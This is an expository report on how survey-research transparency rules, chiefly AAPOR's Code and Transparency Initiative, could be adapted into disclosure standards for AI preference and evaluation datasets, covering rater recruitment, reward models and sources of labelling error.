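# Disclosure standards for AI preference and evaluation datasets, modeled on survey transparency

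## Preference data, evaluation data and the people who produce them

AI developers train and test their systems on people's opinions of what those systems write. A *preference dataset* is a collection of judgements about which of several AI answers is better, used to train or adjust a model. An *evaluation dataset* is a set of prompts, answers and judgements used to measure a model. A disclosure standard for such datasets lists the facts that the producer (the organisation that issues the dataset or publishes the evaluation) must make public about the people who gave the judgements and how it collected them. Many pollsters already work under such rules. No organisation appears to have adopted an equivalent for AI data, so much of the subject is working out which of the pollsters' rules would carry over.

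Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that a person labelling data sees much the same thing as a person filling in a web survey: a question and some answers to choose from. A pollster wants to know what share of a population holds a view, while an AI developer wants patterns that predict judgements nobody has made yet. But both need to ask the right people and get accurate answers.

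### The path of one judgement

Producing preference data begins with choosing prompts. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the usual reference for the whole process, introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. The company removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. For the first version, it had to ask its raters to write prompts because customers seldom sent the kind of instruction it needed.

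Models then write answers, and a rater compares them. OpenAI showed each rater four to nine answers to rank, which yields six to 36 pairs per prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler design, with two answers per prompt, for a dataset that the chip maker NVIDIA released. Its prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five raters then judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and explained their judgment in a sentence or two. They could also reject both answers.

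Raters' choices are processed further before the dataset records them. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded any pair on which even those three differed widely, and any pair that even one rater had rejected outright. This cleaning is sensible, but it raises the agreement among raters, which they report as 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. They list the filtering among the reasons the figure is high. A reader who didn't know the filtering rules could easily take 0.89 as a measure of how much people agree about AI answers in general. OpenAI's raters, on a simpler count, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

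The developer next uses the picks to train a *reward model*, a model that predicts the raters' choice. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

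P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73%, and a lead of about 0.41 raises it to 60%. Training adjusts the scores until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so in this standard version differences between raters can't be separated from the scores.

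In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this stage, without any human labels. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, and many replace some of the raters with AI models. In the original method, though, the opinions of about 40 contractors, expressed through the reward model's scores, determined which answers became more likely.

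Lambert also cautions that "chosen", the label datasets give the winning answer, does not mean correct. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the rater has picked the less bad one.

### The same judgement as a test

Developers also use rater preferences to evaluate finished models. OpenAI's main measure of InstructGPT was rater preference on prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. The contractors who supplied the training data also carried out the main evaluations, so the model might have learned to please those 40 people in particular. OpenAI therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data. This group is a reasonable check on whether the model had learned individual raters' quirks, but because it came through the same vendors, it is a weak check on whether the wider public would share the raters' preferences.

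A much larger study shows how strongly the choice of raters can affect a result. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain at £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic, chatted with two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, and then picked a winner overall and on each of four narrower qualities. The study ranked 28 models. One model from the French company Mistral came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, about twice as much as across ethnic or political groups.

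Petrova and colleagues contrast their method with Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where anyone can compare two anonymous models and vote, so its voters are self-selected. The researchers work for Prolific, the company they used to recruit participants, which gives them a commercial interest in the view that recruitment matters. They have also released their data, so others can check for the age effect.

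### Who the raters are

A *rater* is a person who judges AI output; papers also use the terms annotator, labeler and data worker. Raters work in very different positions.

Anthropic recruited American crowd workers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data. The company told workers that lying isn't helpful but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Readers will interpret "helpful and harmless" differently if they know that so few workers produced most of the data and that they largely applied their own definitions.

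Contractors work under closer supervision, often for an hourly wage, and some are hired for their expertise. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for languages other than English. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, used data from 56 contractors, most of them university graduates, and five of the contractors provided about half of the data.

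A developer's own employees also rate outputs, commonly as a standard of comparison for other raters. The *WebGPT* researchers did about 100 comparison tasks themselves and agreed with their contractors 74% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with one another (73%).

Ordinary users also produce preference data when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers in the course of their own work. The French government runs a site that gathers prompts and votes in French this way. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper that describes the site, mentions that future versions may ask users which broad categories they belong to, on an opt-in basis. Users have one advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted. OpenAI conceded that its contractors had to guess what a customer meant from the prompt alone.

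Producers often use a vendor, a company that finds and manages the raters. *GIM* (2026), which presents a test of AI models that also involved human participants, describes this division of labour unusually plainly. The vendor, Labelbox, recruited people to match the researchers' specifications, checked their credentials, paid them, obtained their consent and handled all contact with them. The researchers approved each profile, set the rules and scored the responses.

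A vendor's practices may affect the preference data it produces. In the NVIDIA dataset, raters from Scale AI tended to state clear preferences, while raters from a second vendor, Translated, tended to give ratings at or near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently. However, the Translated raters also worked on different and possibly easier prompts, so the published figures cannot show whether training caused the difference. Readers can compare the vendors only because NVIDIA named them and said which part of the data each had handled.

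### Checkable judgements and judgements that depend on values

Some judgements have an answer that someone can look up or work out, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, an example from Eckman and colleagues. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check which of two poems meets that requirement. Much of mathematics and programming also has checkable answers, and developers increasingly replace raters with automatic checks for such tasks.

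Nobody can write that check for an engaging story, and for some prompts, the choice between answers depends on more than taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reader would want a reply that draws on faith, another a secular one, and neither is mistaken. To see how common such differences are, the researchers had the polling firm YouGov put 20 everyday prompts to each of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Within every country, people differed widely on whether they favoured traditional or secular answers. The researchers had generated the answers with a model and picked them by hand to bring out these differences, so the survey shows that people disagree when given such a choice, but not how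 often they face one in ordinary use.

Raters often cannot choose the kind of answer they would prefer because it is not among the options. When Zhang and colleagues had models produce sets of four answers in the usual way, between 60% and 80% of the sets contained no answer leaning towards traditional values, or none leaning towards what they call survival values (economic and physical security). A rater who wanted such an answer would have had to pick a different one, and the dataset would have recorded that choice as a preference.

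The boundary between checkable and value-laden judgements is blurred. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which American raters were more likely than Indian raters to see a bird in an ambiguous image. Still, the distinction affects what a reader needs to know. An outsider can test checkable judgements directly and mainly needs to know whether the raters were competent. Value-laden judgements have no correct answers to check against, so a finding that "people prefer A" is incomplete unless it specifies which people.

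### The same 60% from two sources

Suppose two producers each publish a dataset in which 60% of raters preferred answer A to answer B for a question about caring for an elderly parent. One producer asked 20 contractors at a single vendor. The other asked 2,000 adults, 400 in each of five countries.

In the small dataset, 12 people preferred A and eight preferred B, so two changes of mind would make it a tie. In the large one, it would take 200. But the large dataset's total can hide differences between countries. If 90% of people preferred A in two of the countries and only 40% did in the other three, the total would still be 60%, even though B won in most of the countries. A larger group is also not always more reliable. If the question were whether a piece of code was secure, the judgments of 20 security engineers would be more useful than those of 2,000 members of the public. A reward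 model that fitted either dataset perfectly would learn the same lead of about 0.41 for answer A.

Real datasets differ by similar margins. Zhang and colleagues compare their *Community Alignment* dataset, which had 3,603 raters in five countries, with an older one from Anthropic, which had 115. They also list the number of conversations that a typical rater completed, which is 26 for their own dataset and "Unknown" for Anthropic's.

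### Disclosure, certification and data release

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the professional body for survey researchers in the United States. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) requires researchers to disclose enough about how they did the work "to allow for independent review and verification of research claims". This report uses *disclosure* in that sense. A *disclosure item* is one specified fact that a producer must either publish or state to be unknown. The requirement to state what is unknown matters when a vendor holds the facts. AAPOR already asks researchers to say so when the company that collected the data did not supply a detail about the sample.

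CIRQ, a subsidiary of an American trade group for market research, audits firms against ISO 20252:2019, an international standard for research work, and certifies those that meet it. AAPOR runs a voluntary scheme for organisations that pledge to disclose their methods, but it does not certify quality. On its *Transparency Initiative* page, AAPOR says it "makes no judgment about the approach, quality or rigor" of the methods. Its reviewers check only whether the required facts are there, so a firm that interviewed 50 people outside one supermarket could pass if it reported this in full. Eckman and colleagues note that pollsters in the scheme have outperformed those outside it, which suggests that careful firms are more willing to show their methods but is not evidence that publishing a method improves it.

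Releasing the data is separate from describing how it was produced, and producers can do either without the other. AAPOR covers access to datasets under its own heading. It requires researchers to remove anything likely to identify a respondent and lets them withhold the data for up to a year. Anyone can access all 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's older dataset, but users still cannot tell how much a typical rater contributed. A company could also describe its raters in detail while keeping every judgement private.

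That second course is more realistic for the largest developers because, as Lambert writes, they treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. By his account, no open model has yet been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to produce them. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that developers mostly explain what they asked raters to do. They say much less about how they selected and trained the raters or about the raters' backgrounds. Developers could publish these details without releasing the judgements themselves.

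## How survey researchers decide what must be disclosed

AAPOR's Code covers most of a survey researcher's professional conduct, from the treatment of participants to dealings with clients. Its disclosure rules require researchers to provide twelve items when they release results, whether to the public or to a private client, and to make those items easy to find without following a series of links. Researchers must also supply another seven items within 30 days to anyone who asks. The table groups all nineteen items by what they help a reader judge.

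| What a reader can judge | Due with the results | Due within 30 days of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Who was behind the study | Sponsor, original funder and whoever did the work | None |
| Who answered | Population under study; sampling and recruitment | How the panel is run; screening of participants; outcome of each attempted contact |
| What the questions were | Type of study; exact questions and instructions; mode and language; dates | Pictures and other material that participants saw |
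| How answers became results | Weighting; processing and quality checks; use of AI | Training and supervision of interviewers and coders; details needed to repeat a statistical model |
| How far to trust the figures | Number of responses and their precision; limitations | Unweighted size of each subgroup |

Researchers must disclose more about recruitment than about any other topic. They must state whether they drew a *probability sample*, in which every member of the list has a known, non-zero chance of selection, or took volunteers. They describe the *sampling frame*, the list or pool they drew participants from, and name the company that supplied it. They also report any quotas and what they paid participants, even if they paid nothing. For a probability sample, they must also say which part of the population the frame misses. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* (2022) gives the example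 of an address list that might cover only 97% of adults because it leaves out post-office boxes and new buildings.

AAPOR's item on questions requires researchers to disclose the exact wording, any earlier material that could have swayed the answers, and the instructions to everyone involved. For preference data, the nearest equivalent would be the guidelines for raters on what counts as a good answer. AAPOR also requires researchers who categorise content without a formal scheme to disclose that. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to report that it largely let its crowd workers decide what "helpful" meant.

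If a simple random sample of 1,000 people splits evenly on a question, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points. Clustering and weighting generally widen the true margin. The *design effect* is the factor by which they multiply an estimate's variance, compared with a simple random sample. A design effect of 1.5 multiplies the margin by √1.5, which brings it to about 3.8 points. AAPOR requires researchers who use probability samples to say whether their published margin includes this adjustment.

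Two less prominent rules may fit AI data best. When people code content for a study, such as by sorting news articles into categories, the researcher must report how many coders there were, whether anyone measured their agreement, and the result. On request, the researcher must also describe the coders' training and supervision. A rater who checks whether a program runs is doing the same kind of work as these coders. A rater who chooses between a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user is closer to a survey respondent, so the rules on population and recruitment matter more. NVIDIA's dataset covers both programming and ordinary conversation, so it would need both sets of rules.

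### Rules that would suit AI data

AAPOR wrote its Code for research on people's opinions and behaviour, so applying it to AI datasets is an inference. Still, several of its rules address problems that AI developers also face.

Researchers often buy their samples and don't know everything about them. AAPOR requires them to disclose what they don't know about the sample, how a panel operates, and what an AI tool did. In its notes on a draft of the 2026 revision, AAPOR mentions vendors that keep such details proprietary. An AI developer in the same position could write that its vendor would not explain how it recruited the raters. This would be informative to readers and might also put some pressure on the vendor.

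A study that combines several samples or modes must disclose the required items for each one. *Appendix A AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements*, a template for authors in one of AAPOR's journals, also asks them to explain why any item does not apply to a particular data source. In NVIDIA's dataset, for example, a single description of "the annotators" would have hidden the difference between the two vendors' raters.

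Researchers who took no steps to ensure data quality must state that too. Without this rule, a reader can't tell whether a firm that doesn't mention screening for bots skipped it or forgot to report it.

The rule on precision would probably cause AI developers the most trouble. A conventional margin of error relies on known chances of selection, which volunteers don't have. AAPOR therefore allows measures of precision for a non-probability sample only if the researcher defines them and describes the statistical model behind them, including how its assumptions were validated. Otherwise the researcher must say that the sample was not a probability sample, give no measure of precision, and discuss what that means for the conclusions. Most raters applied for the work or signed up to a platform, so for sampling purposes they count as volunteers. A developer that reported a 60% preference "plus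 or minus 3 points" would have to explain what the 3 points describe. They might show how much the result would vary with a fresh set of prompts, but they wouldn't show whether the public would agree with the raters.

### What changed in 2026

AAPOR's list has grown. An earlier revision, covered in Research Live's *Poll transparency top priority in AAPOR code revision*, added the survey's funder, incentives, the coverage of the sampling frame and design effects. AI was the main reason for the 2026 changes. A six-member committee drafted them, and AAPOR's *Call for Comments* (2026) invited members to respond by 8 April. According to AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters* (2026), the Council, AAPOR's governing body, then unanimously approved a revised version and put it to a ballot in May. AAPOR's *2025–2026 Annual Report* (2026) records that 96% of those who voted supported it.

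The new Code has a twelfth item, on the use of AI to collect or process data, and reserves the word "participants" for human beings. It also includes changes that have less to do with AI, such as requiring researchers to give fuller information about their panels on request, because recruitment and turnover affect who is left to answer.

The first draft was stricter than the final text. It included a general requirement that researchers list whatever they had *not* done. AAPOR explained that readers could then tell whether researchers had deliberately skipped a step or had failed to mention it. AAPOR's *Proposed Revision of Code of Professional Ethics Summary* (2026) presented this as a main feature, with incentives and AI as the examples. The final Code keeps the requirement for incentives and adds it for weighting and quality checks, but drops the general version. It also drops the requirement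 to state when no AI was used. If a survey report doesn't mention AI, readers still can't tell whether the researchers avoided it or forgot to report it. AAPOR (2026) gives no reason for the cut in its later summary of the changes.

Another late addition lets researchers link to a vendor's own description of a sample source. This saves work, but the description may cover everyone registered with the vendor rather than the people who took part in a particular study. The same shortcut would be risky for AI data if a vendor assigned a small, unusual group of raters to a project.

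AAPOR now plans to review its Code more often than every five years because the role of AI in survey research is changing so quickly.

### Access to data and complaints

AAPOR expects researchers to share their data, though they may delay doing so for up to a year. If the data from a published study will never be released, the client who commissioned the study must explain why.

AI tools make it easier to match supposedly anonymous records with other sources, and during the 2026 revision of the Code, the AAPOR Council admitted that it was "torn on what to say about this". It asked members whether they could still promise to protect respondents once data left the research team. The final Code requires members to consider what readily available AI tools can do and to take reasonable steps against accidental disclosure. The same risk would apply to a file that contained each rater's age, country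 and hundreds of written explanations.

Anyone may complain about a breach of the Code, even by people or firms that don't belong to AAPOR. Under procedures last revised in May 2009, the chair of AAPOR's standards committee has 45 days to decide, with a colleague, whether to act. If the complaint is about missing information, the chair can ask for it, and supplying it may settle the matter. In more serious cases, the Council can vote for an investigation by three to five AAPOR members, whose names are kept secret from the parties. The Council may then censure the researcher publicly or privately. It can also suspend or expel a member, but it can only censure an outsider. Complaints can also concern academic work. AAPOR has described how a complaint about a survey published in the medical journal *The Lancet* in 2006 went to an investigating committee.

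This enforcement is weak because it depends on someone noticing a problem and on the subject caring about AAPOR's opinion. But it gives outsiders a way to seek a missing fact without having to prove that the survey was wrong.

### The Transparency Initiative

The Transparency Initiative is meant to get organisations to disclose routinely, whereas complaints deal with failures after publication. AAPOR announced it in 2010, and HuffPost's *The T-shirt said it all* reported several "false starts and missed deadlines" before the launch. Johnson, who chaired the committee that ran the initiative, writes in *AAPOR's Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches* that it opened on 8 October 2014.

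Membership is free and open to any survey organisation in any country, including commercial firms. A large organisation can enrol its survey unit alone. Under a similar scheme for AI, a company could enrol its evaluation team without enrolling the people who collect its training data.

To join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, an organisation submits two of its own survey reports and signs an agreement confirming that the staff who publish its surveys know the rules. AAPOR assigns two reviewers, who take about a month to compare the reports with the required items and usually help the applicant fix any gaps. Every two years, an AAPOR committee checks two more reports from each member. Members must follow AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure*, the same twelve items as in the Code, and answer requests for further details within 30 days.

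The scheme also covers subcontracting. A member that hires another firm to do the interviews must ask it for the required information. A member that does interviews for a sponsor must give the sponsor that information, but can't make the sponsor publish it. AI developers and the vendors that manage their raters could divide the duty the same way.

AAPOR does not judge survey methods because it wants readers to "reach their own conclusions regarding survey quality". Judging only disclosure is also practical, because reviewers can agree on whether a report names its sampling frame far more easily than on whether the frame was good enough, and firms with unfashionable methods have less reason to fear review.

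In November 2022, AAPOR said the Initiative was approaching 100 members. Its latest annual report puts the number at 84 after four organisations joined during the year, so more have left than joined since 2022. The committee completed 37 of its two-yearly reviews that year.

### WAPOR and ISO

The World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) has a comparable code with lighter checks. Its 2021 code lists 23 facts to include when reporting a study. In a progress report on new transparency measures, WAPOR (2025) discussed an alliance for organisations. Members would confirm their compliance when they joined, nobody would review their documents, and a committee would look into complaints. The stated aim was to avoid "AAPOR-style TI paperwork".

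WAPOR planned to be much stricter with academic authors. The draft policy for its journal would require them to deposit their data and analysis code in a public archive. If they did not, and the journal had not approved an exemption, it would withdraw its acceptance of the paper. This demands more than AAPOR's review of two written reports, because it lets other researchers rerun the analysis. The deposit alone would not show how a vendor had found the participants.

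ISO 20252 relies on outside auditors such as CIRQ. ISO's *Market, opinion and social research, including insights and data analytics* sets requirements for firms that provide research services. Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard* describes certification as a way for these firms to show that their processes are rigorous and consistent. Daily Research News' *ISO Insight Standard Updated* (2026) reported a new edition on 1 September 2026, to replace the 2019 one. The changes include additions on AI, automation and data quality, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*, and more than 400 agencies worldwide hold third-party certificates.

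Certification is useful to clients because an auditor can inspect a firm's internal work, which a newspaper reader can't do. But it doesn't give the public the facts about a particular survey. Similarly, a company that supplies raters could be certified for its processes while the users of a dataset still don't know who the raters were. AI developers might reasonably want both an audit of the vendor and disclosure for each dataset.

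### Whether members disclose more or poll better

The evidence on disclosure comes mainly from AAPOR's own reviews. In the 2019 round, most members passed without comment, 11 passed with minor suggestions and two needed major revisions. AAPOR found that members often listed the variables used for weighting but not the source of the population figures. Some forgot to say which languages they had offered, and others used "margin of error" for non-probability samples. These omissions by organisations that had volunteered for scrutiny are a good argument for checking. But AAPOR did not compare members with non-members, or with their own reports from before they joined, so the reviews can't show that the Initiative made members more open.

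*What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024), from the polling-analysis site 538, compared pollsters that belonged to the Initiative or shared data with the Roper Center, an archive at Cornell University, with pollsters that did neither. In 2000, the first group was more than 3.5 points more accurate than the second, and about 2.3 points better than an average pollster. By 2022 its advantage had shrunk to about 1.8 points, which was still statistically significant.

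The Initiative opened in 2014, but 538 sorted the pollsters by their status in December 2023, so a firm could count as a member in 2000 even though it joined at least 14 years later. Joining can't have improved polls that the firm had already done, so the early lead again suggests that careful firms were more willing to join. The lead may also exist partly because bad pollsters from 2000 went out of business before they could join. And because 538 combined the Initiative with the Roper Center, its figures don't isolate either one.

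Membership can still be a clue to accuracy, which is how 538 used it. If careful firms tend to join, a reader can learn something from the logo even if joining changes nothing. 538 also cited work by the pollster Mark Blumenthal, who found that firms that released more information were more accurate in the 2022 elections. 538 had first reported this as a long-run pattern, then corrected the article.

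More recent ratings are harder to use as evidence. Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026) reports that the poll received 538's only perfect transparency score in 2024 and came second among more than 500 pollsters in Silver Bulletin's January 2026 ratings. However, Silver Bulletin counts membership of organisations that promote transparency towards a pollster's rating, so an open pollster's high rating partly reflects its openness.

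Transparency did not guarantee accuracy in the 2024 election. 538 had given The New York Times/Siena College its top rating for accuracy and transparency combined, yet the poll was not at the top of the accuracy table in Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, which OnMessage led with an average error of 1.2 points. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a report by a task force of polling experts, examined 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign and found that most choices of method had little relationship to the size of the error.

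Some firms had published too little for Pasek and colleagues to classify their methods, which made it harder to separate the effect of a method from the effect of the firm that used it. For details such as how pollsters identified likely voters, the task force relied on a questionnaire that only some firms completed. These gaps seem a better argument for disclosure than the accuracy rankings, because others need to know a firm's methods to find out which ones work, even if publishing them doesn't improve the firm's own polls.

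### The paperwork objection

Some pollsters think this approach rewards the wrong thing. In July 2025, four American firms, including Rasmussen and Trafalgar, formed a rival association that would choose members by their accuracy, the Washington Examiner reported. Its spokesman, Robert Cahaly of Trafalgar, told the radio station WJBC that the group wanted to focus on accuracy and "not a bunch of silly rules to get in". But he also complained that other pollsters often hid how they worked.

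AAPOR has left itself open to this criticism. Its Code forbids members to cite their membership as evidence of professional competence, and the Initiative does not assess quality. Yet AAPOR encourages organisations to put the Initiative's logo in their advertising and set themselves apart from competitors, and a reader could easily mistake that logo for a seal of approval. Before the 2024 election, AAPOR (2024) also called transparency "the single best indicator" of an organisation trying to do high-quality research, and advised readers to look for membership of the Initiative when assessing a poll's validity.

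But accuracy is a less reliable basis for membership than it may seem. Republican-affiliated firms did slightly better than others in 2024, and Pasek and colleagues suggest that this may be because they tend to publish results more favourable to Republicans. That helps in a year when most polls overstate support for Democrats, and the researchers found no such advantage in 2022. An organization that admitted the most accurate firms from one election could end up selecting for a partisan lean that happened to help that year. Anyone trying to tell skill from luck would want to know how the firms had chosen and weighted their samples, so disclosure would still be needed.

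Pollsters can check an election poll against the vote, and developers can often test a program that a rater preferred. But no later result will show whether a grieving user should have received a religious or a secular reply, so an association that admitted producers on accuracy alone would have no basis for assessing judgements of that kind.

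## Where error enters human judgements of AI output

If no later event can show whether a judgement was right, a reader has to look at how the producer collected it and ask what could have gone wrong. Survey researchers do this with a framework called *total survey error*, which divides the gap between an estimate and the truth by the step that caused it. The framework has two branches. Representation is about who answered, and whether they can stand in for the population the researcher wants to describe. Measurement is about whether their answers capture what the researcher wanted to know.

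### Why more judgements may not help

The textbook Bit by Bit, in *The total survey error framework*, asks readers to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The estimates would scatter around their own average, and that scatter is the variance. Their average might also miss the truth, and the size of the miss is the bias. The two combine in a short formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

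The square root of the result gives the total error in percentage points.

Suppose two models are equally good, so raters who read carefully would split evenly between them. The screen always shows model A's answer first, and in 8% of comparisons the rater simply picks the first answer. Model A gets that 8% plus half of the other 92%, or 54% in all, which is a bias of 4 points. With 10,000 independent judgements, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.5 points, so the total error is √(4² + 0.5²), or about 4.03 points. Collecting another 30,000 judgements would reduce it only to 4.01. A study without the bias would need only about 154 judgements to have the same total error as the original 10,000.

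Software can easily remedy this by showing model A first in a random half of the comparisons, so that the habit helps both models equally. The habit would still shrink a real difference slightly, so that a true preference of 60% would come out as 59.2%. But a reader who sees only "54%, plus or minus 1 point" can't tell whether the producer randomised the order.

In practice, few people calculate the whole formula for mean squared error. Groves and Little (2011), in *2011 Hansen Lecture*, call the division of mean squared error into components the conceptual foundation of survey methodology, but say that measuring many of those components is burdensome and slow. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, say that most surveys don't take the extra steps needed to estimate them. A disclosure standard could therefore hardly require AI developers to report a single figure for total error,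 but it could ask for the facts others need to judge each source of error or to repeat the study with one thing changed.

### The framework applied to preference data

Researchers have extended the framework beyond surveys before. *TED-On* (2019) adapted it to the traces people leave on online platforms. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course at AAPOR's conference, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) mapped the framework's main components onto data labelling. The table below builds on that mapping and on the earlier paper by Eckman and colleagues, which covers refusals and weighting. The row on processing is an inference.

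| Component | Question about a survey | Question about preference data |
|---|---|---|
| *Measurement* | | |
| Validity | Does the question capture the concept? | Does "better" mean to raters what the developer wants the model to learn? |
| Measurement error | Do wording, interviewers or carelessness distort the answers? | Do instructions, screen layout or shortcuts distort the choices? |
| Processing error | Did coding or editing change the answers? | Did averaging or filtering change the choices? |
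| *Representation* | | |
| Coverage | Whom does the sampling frame miss? | Who could never have become a rater, and which prompts were never in the pool? |
| Sampling | Whom did the researchers select? | Which raters and which prompts did the producer select? |
| Nonresponse | Who declined to answer? | Who turned the work down or gave it up? |
| Adjustment | Did weighting bring the sample closer to the population? | Did the producer weight the raters at all? |

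The survey model fits preference datasets imperfectly because a pollster writes the questions and usually reports each one separately, whereas a preference dataset pools judgements across a sample of prompts. A different sample could change the result even if the same people judged it. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter deal with this by adding a column for the items that people label.

Models also write the answers that raters choose between, and careful recruitment of raters can't make up for the kinds of answer that Zhang and colleagues found missing. A pollster who left out a popular answer could spot the mistake by rereading the questionnaire, but a dataset producer with 40,000 pairs of answers would have to search for the gap deliberately.

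The third problem is that AI developers often don't name the target population. Eckman and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had not settled whether it means the people who regularly use a model or everyone the model affects. Two years later, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter still posed this as a question in their slides. Without a named population, nobody can say how biased a result on a value-laden question is. If a producer says that a dataset should reflect adults in five countries, others can check that claim.

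The rest of this section deals with measurement, which can go wrong even if the raters match the population perfectly.

### How a rater arrives at a choice

Eckman and colleagues describe four steps in answering a survey question. A rater comparing two replies about caring for an elderly parent first works out what "helpful" means in the task, then recalls anything relevant, such as what a care home costs. The rater next forms a view and finally fits it to the options on the screen. Each step can fail, and people skip steps to save effort, which survey researchers call *satisficing*. A satisficing rater might read the first reply, find it acceptable and move on.

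Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn such failures into a statistical model. In its simplest form:

label = truth + item error + rater error + momentary error

Item error comes from ambiguous material, such as the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Rater error is stable within a person. For example, someone without medical knowledge may wrongly reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. Momentary error is a lapse, as when a rater correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then later rejects the same claim while tired or distracted.

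A producer can detect rater error by giving several people the same item, and momentary error by giving the same person the same item twice. Item error is the hardest to detect because it can bias all the raters in the same direction, so that they agree on a wrong answer.

That version assumes one truth per item. Chew and colleagues also describe a version in which each rater has their own truth, which suits value-laden tasks better. A rater who prefers a religious reply to a grieving user is then in error only if the rating departs from their own view, even if other raters disagree. Chew and colleagues found evidence for each kind of error in a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another, but they have not shown how large each kind of error is in preference data.

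The distinction makes agreement a less reliable measure of quality. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that teams rely on agreement because it is easy to calculate, although raters may agree because they have all misread an instruction in the same way. They distinguish five causes of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions can fix an ambiguity, but they can't resolve a difference over religion, and pressing raters to agree would only hide it. A reader can't tell from the 73% agreement among OpenAI's raters which of these causes lay behind the other 27%.

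### Instructions and wording

A single word can change a survey result. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) mentions the classic comparison between asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television and asking whether it should "allow" them. Answers to opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than answers to factual ones.

Raters usually get far more text than survey respondents, but they may not read it. Eckman and colleagues cite survey research in which people tended to skip instructions and ignore links to definitions, especially when they thought they already knew the concept. OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT put extra information about three of its questions behind links or pop-ups. Survey respondents also tend to leave out less common cases when a question lists only common examples, and raters likewise rely too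 heavily on the examples in their guidelines.

In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on how the wording or reading level of instructions affects labels. The argument for publishing instructions therefore rests largely on evidence from surveys, and on common sense, since nobody can work out what raters meant by "better" without knowing how the producer defined it for them.

### Screen layout and order

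Kern and colleagues tested the effect of layout directly. In late 2022, they recruited 917 Americans through Prolific to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Every layout used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and three people judged each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
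|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| A screen for each question, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| A screen for each question, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both options together may have made them dwell on the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the hate-speech button always came first, and the researchers regret not having tested the reverse order.

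They then trained language models on each set of labels. The models' accuracy at spotting offensive tweets, averaged so that offensive and inoffensive tweets counted equally, ranged from 77.2% for the single-screen labels to 80.2% for the best of the others. The researchers measured accuracy against the labels from all five layouts combined, as they had no independent truth to compare with. The experiment therefore shows that layout changes the labels and the models, but it does not show which layout is right.

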